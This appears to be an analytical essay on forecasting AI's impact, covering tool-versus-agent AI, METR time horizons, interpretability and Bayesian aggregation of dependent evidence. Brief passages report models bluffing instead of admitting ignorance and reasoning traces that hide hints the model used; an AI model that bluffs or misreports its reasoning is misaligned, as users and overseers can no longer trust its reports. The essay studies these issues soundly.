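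Strong models differ widely in how often they bluff. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and a November follow-up, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured how often models guess instead of admitting they don't know, on factual questions they fail to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are leading models, so knowing that a model ranks near the top barely helps predict whether it will bluff.

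General cognitive capability, by definition, requires human-level ability in most fields of mental work. Abilities that rise together but start from different levels will reach human level at different times. This could produce the narrow case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI research is automated well before other valuable work. A forecaster can reasonably treat AI improvement as mostly one quantity, but still has to estimate how far each field lags behind the leading one. Those lags could be a few months or many years, and a strong general factor is not evidence for either.

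### The argument that tools become agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A very capable system could likewise display its conclusions and leave people to decide whether to act on them.

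The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would win commercially. Once a system is fast and good, the person who has to approve each step becomes the slowest and most expensive part of the process, and a competitor who removes that person will get ahead. Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and which line of calculation to drop learns more than one that has to work with whatever a person gives it. If that's right, agency helps to produce capability, and the two can't be developed separately for long.

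Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the commercial argument and two others. The second is that training might produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended to build, and the third is that a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them more consistent. She thinks all three share a weakness because people use "goal-directed" to mean different things.

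The dangerous meaning of agency is close to what economists call utility maximisation, which means always taking the action that best serves a fixed goal. Such a system would seek control of anything that might help, which in the end means everything. No physical system can do the calculations this requires, so every real system falls short to some degree. Grace imagines a range of thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a better one also opens the windows. One much further along the range upgrades your house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

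Useful systems could sit near the ordinary end. Grace describes a household robot made of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house very reliably, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded.

She also thinks the market creates incentives both for and against goal-directed AI. Buyers want to hand over an objective and have the system work out the steps, but they don't want it to use means they would object to. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If strong goal-directedness is as hard to handle as its critics believe, customers have a reason to buy less goal-directed systems.

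Grace answers the consistency argument with an example. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it doesn't always rank oranges above pears, and corrects this by lowering oranges to the level of pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to both oranges and pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that most corrections would do better than this one, but she argues that knowing a system is under some pressure towards consistency isn't enough to predict how consistent it will become, or how fast.

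Even a consistent maximiser needn't be dangerous if its goals are short-term. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game won't spend time raising money for chess lessons.

A few months before ChatGPT came out, Grace raised the possibility that demand would be mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Branwen's commercial argument has held up better on this point, since AI companies now compete to sell agents that take on a whole software task. But those agents are goal-directed only in a modest sense. Given a bug, they look for the fault, try a repair and run the tests. This counts as agency, though a loss of human control requires something closer to the mining empire.

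### Whether long tasks need separate training

METR's time horizons are the best available measure of agency in the modest sense. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and they estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

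METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon isn't the length of time a system can work alone, and that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a skilled person would. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such tasks take persistence as well as skill, so time horizons are some evidence of agency.

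The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new measurements have an error of that size, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

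Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty, and the recent ones have been harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

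There is decent evidence that performance on long tasks rises with general capability. Zhu's four economic benchmarks include tests of multi-step work with tools. If agency were a separate ability, these benchmarks should have formed their own factor, but they didn't under the rule he had fixed in advance. Models' average scores on all the other exams predicted most of the variation in their scores on these four.

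The evidence for separate training comes from how the gains happened. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has driven the progress in coding and mathematics. It works best where a computer can check the answer, and is much harder to use when success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new direction for research.

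METR included some tasks of that sort. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, so models are behind on these tasks but still improving. But they would not be behind if agentic skill followed automatically from general ability.

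Work inside companies seems to lag even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from general capability scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios, because Naam had to convert one kind of score into another to get them, and the companies may not have defined a task as METR does. Shorter horizons on internal work are believable, however, because METR finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

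This may be because the internal work calls for judgment that models lack, or because it depends on background that a new hire would also lack. METR compares its human testers to new hires and freelancers because they lack such background. If missing background is the problem, better access to a company's files and history would fix it without any gain in general capability.

Long autonomous work therefore needs separate training, but nearly every AI company has a strong commercial reason to provide it. None of these measurements is evidence about agency in the dangerous sense, since a system could have a time horizon of a thousand hours and still stop as soon as its owner asked it to.

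### Where opacity comes from

Training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever way reduces its errors, whether or not people can understand the result. This makes weak systems opaque as well as strong ones.

In the mid-1990s, for example, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the low-risk ones home. A small neural network was among the most accurate. A simpler model, trained on the same records, produced a set of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The records showed this pattern because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their risk of dying. The computer scientist Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, advised against using it on patients because it had probably learned the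 same pattern and might have learned other misleading ones that nobody knew to look for. The network had a tiny fraction of a modern chatbot's ability, but it was already too opaque to use.

A small network can also be hard to understand when its task is trivial. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network treated the numbers as rotations and combined them with trigonometry. No programmer would have written the sum that way, and it took skilled people a lot of work to discover the method.

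### The state of interpretability

Interpretability research tries to reverse this opacity. Amodei's 30 million concepts came from a method that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label. Anthropic's researchers then traced how such pieces influence one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how one Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated roughly how big the answer was, while another determined that its last digit was 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

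The method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these were short prompts.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was less encouraged. In March 2025 it reported that the same kind of labelled pieces did worse than a much simpler technique at spotting harmful requests, and it cut back its work on them. By the end of that year the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to partial methods that it could test on specific safety problems. At the start of 2026, researchers could answer some questions about some of a model's behaviour, but they didn't agree that a full account was a sensible goal. Amodei's bet was on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, a period that ends between 2030 and 2035, so it's too early to say he was wrong.

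More capable systems may not be more opaque. Larger models have more parameters to explain, but capable systems can also do some of the explaining. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019, and to score how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. Only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions scored well. More capable models should write better descriptions, and automating invention would also speed up interpretability research.

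Reasoning models have also made one part of the process easier to read, since they write out their reasoning before they answer. That written reasoning isn't always accurate or complete. When Anthropic slipped hints into test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used a hint to reach its answer, but its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. So greater capability has made models more opaque in some ways and less opaque in others, and nobody knows which effect will be larger in ten years.

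### What opacity does to a forecast

Opacity widens the range of outcomes that a forecaster should allow for. By itself it doesn't move the middle of the range.

Suppose a thousand hospitals each buy a diagnostic device, and 5% of such devices lead to a serious accident. If the devices are all different and unrelated, a forecaster should expect 50 accidents, and the true number will almost certainly fall between 30 and 70. Now suppose that all the hospitals run copies of one opaque AI system. The forecaster thinks there is a one-in-six chance that it contains a flaw that will cause an accident in 25% of the hospitals. Without the flaw, the rate will be 1%. The expected number is still 50, because a sixth of 250 plus five sixths of 10 is 50, but the actual number will be about 10 or about 250.

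Somebody who could read the system would know which case holds, and five times out of six they would lower the forecast. A person who raises every estimate of disaster on hearing that nobody understands AI is assuming that the hidden facts are bad.

The case is different if the 5% comes from devices whose makers could find and fix flaws before sale. That rate already includes the benefit of inspection, which an opaque system loses, so its accident rate should be higher than 5%. Opacity is a reason to adjust a base rate in a particular direction only when the record depended on people being able to look inside. That is true of aircraft accidents, much less true of drug accidents, and not true at all of economic growth.

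### How separable the two features are

Agency in the modest sense is barely separable from general cognitive capability. It needs its own training, but companies are already paying for that, so a forecaster who is confident that machines will do most mental work at human level should be almost as confident that some of those machines will be agents. Agency therefore deserves very little weight as an extra reason to distrust base rates.

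Agency in the dangerous sense is much more separable from general cognitive capability. Grace's objections are good, and success at long tasks doesn't answer them. A forecaster could be sure that AI will have that capability and still give any probability from, say, 5% to 50% that it will pursue goals its owners would stop if they could. Much of the disagreement about human control is about this probability.

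Opacity is the easiest of the three to separate from the others. A pneumonia model was already opaque in the 1990s, and AI could become less opaque while it gets stronger. Learning that AI had reached general cognitive capability should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether AI systems will be opaque, but it should make them think opacity matters much more, because only a capable system with aims of its own could use it deliberately.

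## How to add up reasons that depend on one another

Tripling the odds once for each of the five features raises a forecast from 5% to about 93%, but this is right only if the features are conditionally independent. If the five are one reason, the odds triple only once and the forecast rises to 14%.

Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given a hypothesis if, once you know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one of them tells you nothing about the other. In symbols,

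P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H),

and the same equation has to hold with "not H" in place of H. Only then can you multiply the likelihood ratios.

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) use the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both tell you to expect a thunderstorm tomorrow. Suppose no storm is coming. If the friends reached their opinions separately, Alex's mistake doesn't make Jessie any more likely to make it too. If they both heard the same mistaken radio forecast, it does, and multiplying their likelihood ratios counts the forecast twice. Two good judges of the weather will usually agree because both are usually right, so the problem is a tendency to be wrong together, not agreement alone.

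The five features could all mislead a forecaster in the same way, because they are not conditionally independent given whether AI will break with the past, which is what the forecaster wants to know. Even if you knew that no break was coming, learning that AI could automate invention would make you think it more likely that AI had general cognitive capability, and so you would expect agency as well.

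### Five features with one cause

Let G be the claim that AI reaches general cognitive capability, and suppose it has a probability of 0.3. All the figures here are purely illustrative. If G is true, the base rate fails and the probability of a sharp break is 0.6. If G is false, AI is like earlier technologies and the probability of a break is the base rate of 5%. Each feature has a probability of 0.9 if G is true and 0.3 if it is false, since weaker systems have had some of these features too. Once you know whether G is true, learning that AI has one feature doesn't change the probability of the others or of a break.

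Before looking at any features, the forecaster should put the chance of a break at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5%. This is well above 5% because it allows for the chance of G.

Suppose the forecaster observes all five features. The odds on G start at 3 to 7, and each feature triples them, so they become 729 to 7, which makes G 99% likely. The chance of a break is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 59%.

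Another forecaster leaves G out and asks how much each feature on its own raises the chance of a break. Each feature appears in 80% of cases with a break and 39% of cases without one, so its likelihood ratio is about 2.05. That ratio is correct for any single feature, but the forecaster multiplies the odds by it five times, which raises them 36-fold and gives a forecast of 91%.

| Features observed | Chance of G | Chance of a break | Chance of a break if you multiply the ratios |
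|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| 1 | 56% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 79% | 49% | 53% |
| 3 | 92% | 56% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 58% | 83% |
| 5 | 99% | 59% | 91% |

The extra 32 points come from undercounting the futures that have all five features but no break. Among 1,000 possible futures that fit these figures, AI reaches G in 300, and a break follows in 180 of those. In the other 120, AI has general cognitive capability but the old pattern survives, perhaps because clinical trials and cautious employers slow everything down. About 71 of those 120 have all five features. The forecaster who multiplies the ratios groups the 120 with the 665 futures that have neither G nor a break, and assumes that the features occur independently of one another across all 785. On that assumption, only about 7 futures without a break would have all five features, but the true number is about 72.

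The later features add little evidence because, once the earlier ones are present, they are likely with or without a break. Among futures that have the first four features, 90% of those with a break also have the fifth, compared with 86% of those without one. The fifth feature's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.04, down from 2.05 for the first.

For the same reason, the number of features on the list hardly affects the correct forecast. Copyability and opacity are poor evidence for G because weak AI systems have them too. Dropping them lowers the correct forecast from 59% to 56% and the mistaken one from 91% to 70%. Adding five more features of the same kind leaves the correct forecast just under 60% but raises the mistaken one to 99.7%.

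All this assumes that the forecaster has *observed* the features. Nobody has yet seen AI take over invention in fields as different as corn and aircraft engines. If a forecaster expects that only because they expect G, their prediction follows from their belief in G and isn't evidence for it. If all five features are predictions of this kind, the forecast should stay at 21.5%.

### The ceiling and how to raise it

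The correct forecast is an average of 60% and 5%, weighted by the chances that G is true and that it is false. Evidence about G can't raise that average above 60%. To go higher, a forecaster needs evidence about what happens once AI has general cognitive capability. Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing about this when they discussed drug trials and self-driving cars.

The 0.6 chance of a break given G therefore deserves most of the forecaster's attention. If the starting probability of G were 0.1 instead of 0.3, five observed features would still bring the forecast to 58%. If the chance of a break given G were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the forecast would be about 30%, however many features were observed.

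The ceiling rises if a feature affects the outcome other than as evidence of G. Opacity plausibly does, at least in a forecast about whether societies will keep learning safely from accidents. Suppose AI systems have an 80% chance of being opaque whether or not they reach G, so that opacity is no evidence about G. Suppose also that, with G, the old pattern of learning from accidents fails 70% of the time if the systems are opaque and 20% of the time if developers can read them. Without G, the figures are 6% and 1%. Weighted by the chance of opacity, the failure rates average 60% with G and 5% without it, as before.

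A forecaster who has observed the other four features but knows nothing about opacity gives a forecast of 58%. Learning that the systems are opaque raises the forecast to 68%, and the new ceiling is 70%. Learning that developers can read the systems lowers it to 19%. The drop is about four times as large as the rise because the forecaster already expected opacity, and the 60% mostly reflected that expectation.

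In a growth forecast, opacity has no such route to faster growth, so it doesn't raise the ceiling. Copyability does have one, but any sensible estimate of the chance of a break given G already assumes that the systems can be copied, so raising the ceiling for copyability would count it twice.

### How many independent reasons the features are worth

The common-cause model requires five or six probabilities that nobody knows. A cruder method needs only one number, which measures how much the reasons tend to be wrong together.

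Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of their estimates is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If m people's errors were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so n correlated sources are worth m independent ones. This is a result of Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who worked mainly with errors that follow a joint normal distribution. Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent sources. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so even a million sources with that correlation are worth no more than 1.25.

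The formula applies to estimates of a number, whereas the five features are reasons for a yes-or-no conclusion. It still works if you treat the reasons as equally strong noisy signals with normally distributed errors. Five reasons worth 1.2 independent ones then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of one reason raised to the power 1.2. With a ratio of 3 and a starting forecast of 5%, the results are as follows.

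| Correlation between the reasons' errors | Five reasons are worth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which most people would call weak, removes 40 points.

Actual correlations between sources are often higher than that. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, which would make the thirteen worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. In other studies the correlations between experts ran from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures exaggerate the problem because they are correlations between forecasts, not between errors. Two perfect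 forecasters would have a correlation of 1 even though neither made any errors.

Where researchers have measured shared errors, they greatly reduce the gain from combining forecasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from many research teams. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the typical model beat a simple baseline by 13% and the combined forecast beat it by 34%. The paper calculates that the combined forecast's margin would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. That looks too high, because the error of an average normally shrinks with the square root of the number of models, which for 28 models gives about 84%. By either figure, bias and shared errors removed most of the possible gain.

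AI systems share errors too, so agreement among several chatbots on a forecast is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 models on estimation questions had an average correlation of 0.83, although a few extreme questions inflated the figure and more robust measures gave about 0.65. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten AI judges by giving each of five small models two styles of prompt, then had them choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

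Hossain and colleagues also found that the average correlation between pairs of judges can fall while the majority's decisions get worse. This can happen when a few judges share a blind spot and the rest don't, because weak dependence among all the judges and strong dependence among a few can produce the same average.

The five features are probably of the second kind. The automation of invention and recursive improvement overlap heavily, while opacity has little to do with either, so a single ρ for all ten pairs would be too low for some and too high for others. The common-cause model gives a rough idea of their combined effect. Its five features raise the odds of a break by a factor of 5.4, about as much as 2.3 independent features would, and adding more features to the model could never raise that total above 2.4.

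### Whether varied evidence counts for more

Even if dependence weakens evidence, varied evidence is not always preferable. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions in the early 2000s, and *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) explains how they arise.

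Suppose each kit for detecting lead in water has a 20% chance of working. A working kit is always right, while a broken one gives a positive result at random 20% of the time, whatever is in the water. Before testing, you think there is a 50% chance that the water contains lead. If you test the water twice with one kit and get two positives, the probability of lead is 88%. If you use two kits and get one positive from each, it is only 84%.

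A broken kit would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so a second positive from the same kit is good evidence that it works. With two kits, each has produced only one positive, so you are less sure that each one works. The second kit protects you against relying on a single broken one, but in this case that protection matters less than the confidence you gain from using the same kit twice.

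Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to the idea that an unreliable source gives random answers. Many broken instruments are stuck on one answer. Suppose 20% of broken kits always show positive and 80% always show negative. Testing the water again with the same kit then adds no information, so two positives from one kit leave the probability at 69%, where the first positive put it. Positives from two different kits still raise it to 84%, so varied evidence again gives stronger support.

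Claveau then allowed sources to be partly independent, as two laboratories are if they share some equipment, and found that a little more independence could sometimes weaken the confirmation. Landes traced these new exceptions to Claveau's measure of partial independence, which led to inconsistencies. Landes also showed that the new exceptions disappear under a simpler measure, although the ones that Bovens and Hartmann found remain.

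Evidence can also vary in what it is about. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier compare two reports about the same consequence of a hypothesis with two reports about different consequences. In one of their examples, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source leaves the probability at 79% if it is about the same consequence, but lowers it to 67% if it is about a different one.

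More evidence in favour has made the hypothesis less likely. Each consequence is rare even if the hypothesis is true, so two of them together would be surprising. A simpler explanation is that the source says yes to everything. The probability of that rises from 8% at the start to 39% after one report and 67% after two.

People often hear about AI in this way. If one enthusiast tells you that AI is unprecedented because it improves itself, and then adds that it can be copied, has goals, is understood by nobody and will invent things, the growing list should make you wonder how reliable the enthusiast is. Five separate specialists who each vouched for one feature would be much more convincing.

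Varied evidence is still worth seeking despite these exceptions. In this model, testing a second consequence is the worse choice in 28% of the possible settings when the two reports share a source, and in 18% when they come from separate sources. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. Whether the five features make a stronger case than a shorter, less varied list therefore depends on how far you trust whoever compiled them.

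### When nobody knows how the reasons are related

Each of these methods requires some knowledge of how the reasons depend on one another. Pilditch and colleagues point out that different causes can produce the same correlation. Two doctors may agree because they had similar training, read the same test results or talked to each other, and each case calls for a different correction. They also argue that the usual Bayesian tools can't, even in principle, handle a social network in which the sources also talk to one another. AI forecasters constantly read one another's work, so we may be unable to calculate correctly how much their reasons depend on one another.

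A cautious forecaster could then ask which rule does best in the worst case. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, studied someone who knows exactly how informative each source is but not how the sources are correlated. They proved that with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the safest strategy is to use only the best source.

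Their example is a Covid treatment for patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treating a Covid patient gains 30 points, and treating a flu patient loses 20. Of Covid patients, 90% have a cough and 50% have a fever. Of flu patients, 50% have a cough and 90% have a fever. Doctors who treat everyone with a cough gain ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20), or 8.5 points per patient on average. Doctors who treat everyone without a fever gain 6.5.

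Treating everyone who has a cough gains 8.5 however cough and fever are correlated, and no other rule can guarantee as much. If the two symptoms are independent within each disease, the best rule is to treat anyone who has a cough or has no fever, which gains 8.75. But nobody has studied the symptoms together, and in the worst case this rule gains only 7.5. In that case, every Covid patient without a fever also has a cough, so including people without a fever adds no Covid patients, and no flu patient without a fever has a cough, so it adds as many flu patients as possible.

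The equivalent advice for a planner who must either keep or abandon a base rate is to decide using only the most convincing of the five features. If each feature has a likelihood ratio of 3, the worst case is that all five are the same evidence, and the planner should act as if the chance of a break were 14%.

With more decisions, the safest strategy can use more sources. If the doctors also have a flu treatment, with the payoffs reversed, their safest course is to base the Covid decision on the cough and the flu decision on the fever. That guarantees 17 points, while using either symptom for both decisions guarantees 15. A planner deciding separately about growth and accidents could likewise rely on copyability for growth and opacity for accidents, if those were the strongest reasons in each case.

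Using only the strongest argument is a bad general rule, though. Pilditch and colleagues criticise a version that would rate one witness as highly as that witness plus thousands of independent ones who are only slightly less reliable. The theorem also assumes that you know each source's strength exactly, which nobody does for the five features. And de Oliveira and colleagues say that their approach best suits a guideline set in advance and applied to many cases, such as a treatment rule. The arrival of advanced AI is a single case, and forecasters have already seen some of the evidence. The 14% is a useful lower figure for them to compare with the others, but a forecaster with good grounds for thinking that two reasons are mostly separate should go above it.

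### How people combine dependent reasons

People tend not to make these corrections without help. Economists call it correlation neglect when someone treats two signals as conditionally independent and they aren't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who does this with their own judgment and an AI system's advice. If the two share information, the person counts it twice.

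Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, ran the best-known test of whether people allow for overlap between their sources, at the University of Bonn. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy estimate. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and reports from three go-betweens, each of whom had averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. The instructions explained the setup at length, and participants had to answer questions about it before they could start.

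In one round the true number was 10, and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The first group saw those numbers, while the second saw 12 and the average of 12 with each of the other three estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another estimate can work out that the other estimate is 9. The best estimate for either group is the average of the four original numbers, 7.75. Someone who averages the second group's numbers gets 9.88, because the 12 then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. In the 2013 version of the paper, the median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

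(The true number was 10, so the people who double-counted happened to come closer in this round. Over ten rounds they did worse.)

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who corrected fully for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignored it. With 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.05 for those who saw the original estimates and 0.68 for those who saw the overlapping reports. The first group earned about 13 euros each and the second about 10. When the prize was tripled, the median in the second group was still 0.65. Participants did not improve over the ten rounds. When they traded assets whose value depended on the same estimates, those who saw overlapping reports pushed prices too high whenever A's estimate was too high and too low whenever it was too low.

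The average doesn't show how much people differed. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of participant, about a sixth of the people corrected almost completely, and the rest corrected very little.

Most of the people who failed could do the arithmetic but didn't notice that they needed to. In a simpler version of the task the median score fell to 0.00, and drawing people's attention to the overlap and to the original estimates also helped a lot. The features of AI are a harder case because forecasters aren't given a diagram of which reasons share a source. A forecaster can still ask of each feature whether they would believe in it, and whether it would matter, if AI never reached general cognitive capability. Features that fail this test, like the go-betweens' reports, partly repeat something the forecaster has already counted.

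People can also give too little weight to reasons that overlap only slightly. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that participants gave too much weight to signals with moderate or strong correlations but too little to signals with weak ones. A forecaster who has just learned about double counting might make the second mistake by discarding opacity along with the other claimed novel features, even when forecasting accidents, which opacity can contribute to independently of the others.

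## When one difference is enough and when all are needed

Forecasters can treat a feature as evidence once they have observed it, but most of the five features are still predictions in the strong forms that might break an old pattern. AI has not yet taken over invention in every field, and nobody knows whether recursive improvement will sustain itself. A forecaster has to give each claim a probability and then decide how many must be true for the old pattern to break.

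The number of features an argument needs depends on its conclusion. A single feature may be enough to undercut a base rate. The record of people controlling their tools comes from tools without goals, so agency alone is a reason to doubt that base rate, whether or not the claims about copying and invention hold. A forecast of explosive growth usually depends on several claims all being true, namely that AI automates research, that labs copy the automated researchers cheaply, and that the resulting loop keeps speeding up.

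### The same five features, counted two ways

Suppose that a forecaster gives each of the five features a 50% chance, that any one of them would undercut the base rate, and that the full scenario needs all five.

If each of the five features has a 50% chance of holding and they are independent, all five fail one time in 32, so the chance that at least one holds is 97%. The chance that all five hold is 3%. If the features are perfectly dependent, so that they are really one claim, both chances are 50%.

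Now let the features have a common cause with a probability of 0.5. Each feature has a probability of 0.9 if the cause is present and 0.1 if it is absent, so each still has a 50% chance overall. Then

P(at least one) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.1⁵) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 70%,

P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

The table adds the same figures for three features, since only recursive improvement, copyability and the automation of invention have much bearing on growth.

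| How the features are related | At least one of five | All five | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96.9% | 3.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Common cause | 70.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Perfectly dependent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Distrusting the base rate takes only one real difference, while the full scenario needs all five. If the features tend to occur together, the first case is weaker and the second is stronger. Of 1,000 futures that fit the common-cause figures, about 295 have all five features and about 295 have none. If the features were independent, only about 31 would have all five and about 31 would have none. An enthusiast who argues that at least one of five differences must be real and a sceptic who argues that five uncertain things can't all come true are both wrongly treating the features as independent.

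The figures for "at least one" also depend on one feature being enough, which is often doubtful. Labs can already copy AI systems, so a forecaster who counted copyability in its ordinary sense would have to reject the growth record today, even though that record covers decades of ordinary software. Copyability weakens the growth record as evidence only when the thing copied is very capable, so it again depends on the common cause.

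The features a full scenario needs also vary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors together for every kind of catastrophe, because which factors matter depends on how the catastrophe happens. Explosive growth, for instance, doesn't require opacity, which would probably slow adoption. A sceptic who counts opacity as a requirement therefore underestimates how likely explosive growth is.

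### Multiplying the steps of a long argument

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from keeping voters' attention to getting a majority at the convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of one in 64. By the following March Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination, which he did.

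Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this forecast to illustrate a general mistake. People multiply the probabilities they would give each stage today, when they should estimate each one assuming all the earlier stages have happened. They also overlook ways the outcome could happen without a given stage. And because they tend to avoid extreme probabilities, they can push their estimate for almost anything towards zero by adding stages.

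The common-cause example shows how much the first error matters. The first feature has a 50% chance. The second has an 82% chance given the first, because the first makes the common cause much more likely. The third has an 89% chance given the first two, and the last two each have about a 90% chance given those before them. Multiplying these gives the correct chance of all five, 30%. A forecaster who uses 50% for every feature gets 3%.

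Trump's stages probably had a common cause too, in that whatever made him popular enough to survive the first four also helped him with the last two. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, argue that such dependence can largely determine the answer. They also note that all 17 candidates faced similar stages. If each had a 1-in-64 chance, the chances would add up to only about 27%, yet somebody had to win. This argument is weaker, because Silver thought Trump's position was unusually bad. In the passage quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he expected the party to go to extraordinary lengths to stop Trump if he got that far.

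Silver later decided that 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable, according to the essay quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). To reach that range, he would have needed an average of about 70% per stage instead of 50%, a change that looks modest at each stage but multiplies the final estimate by six or more.

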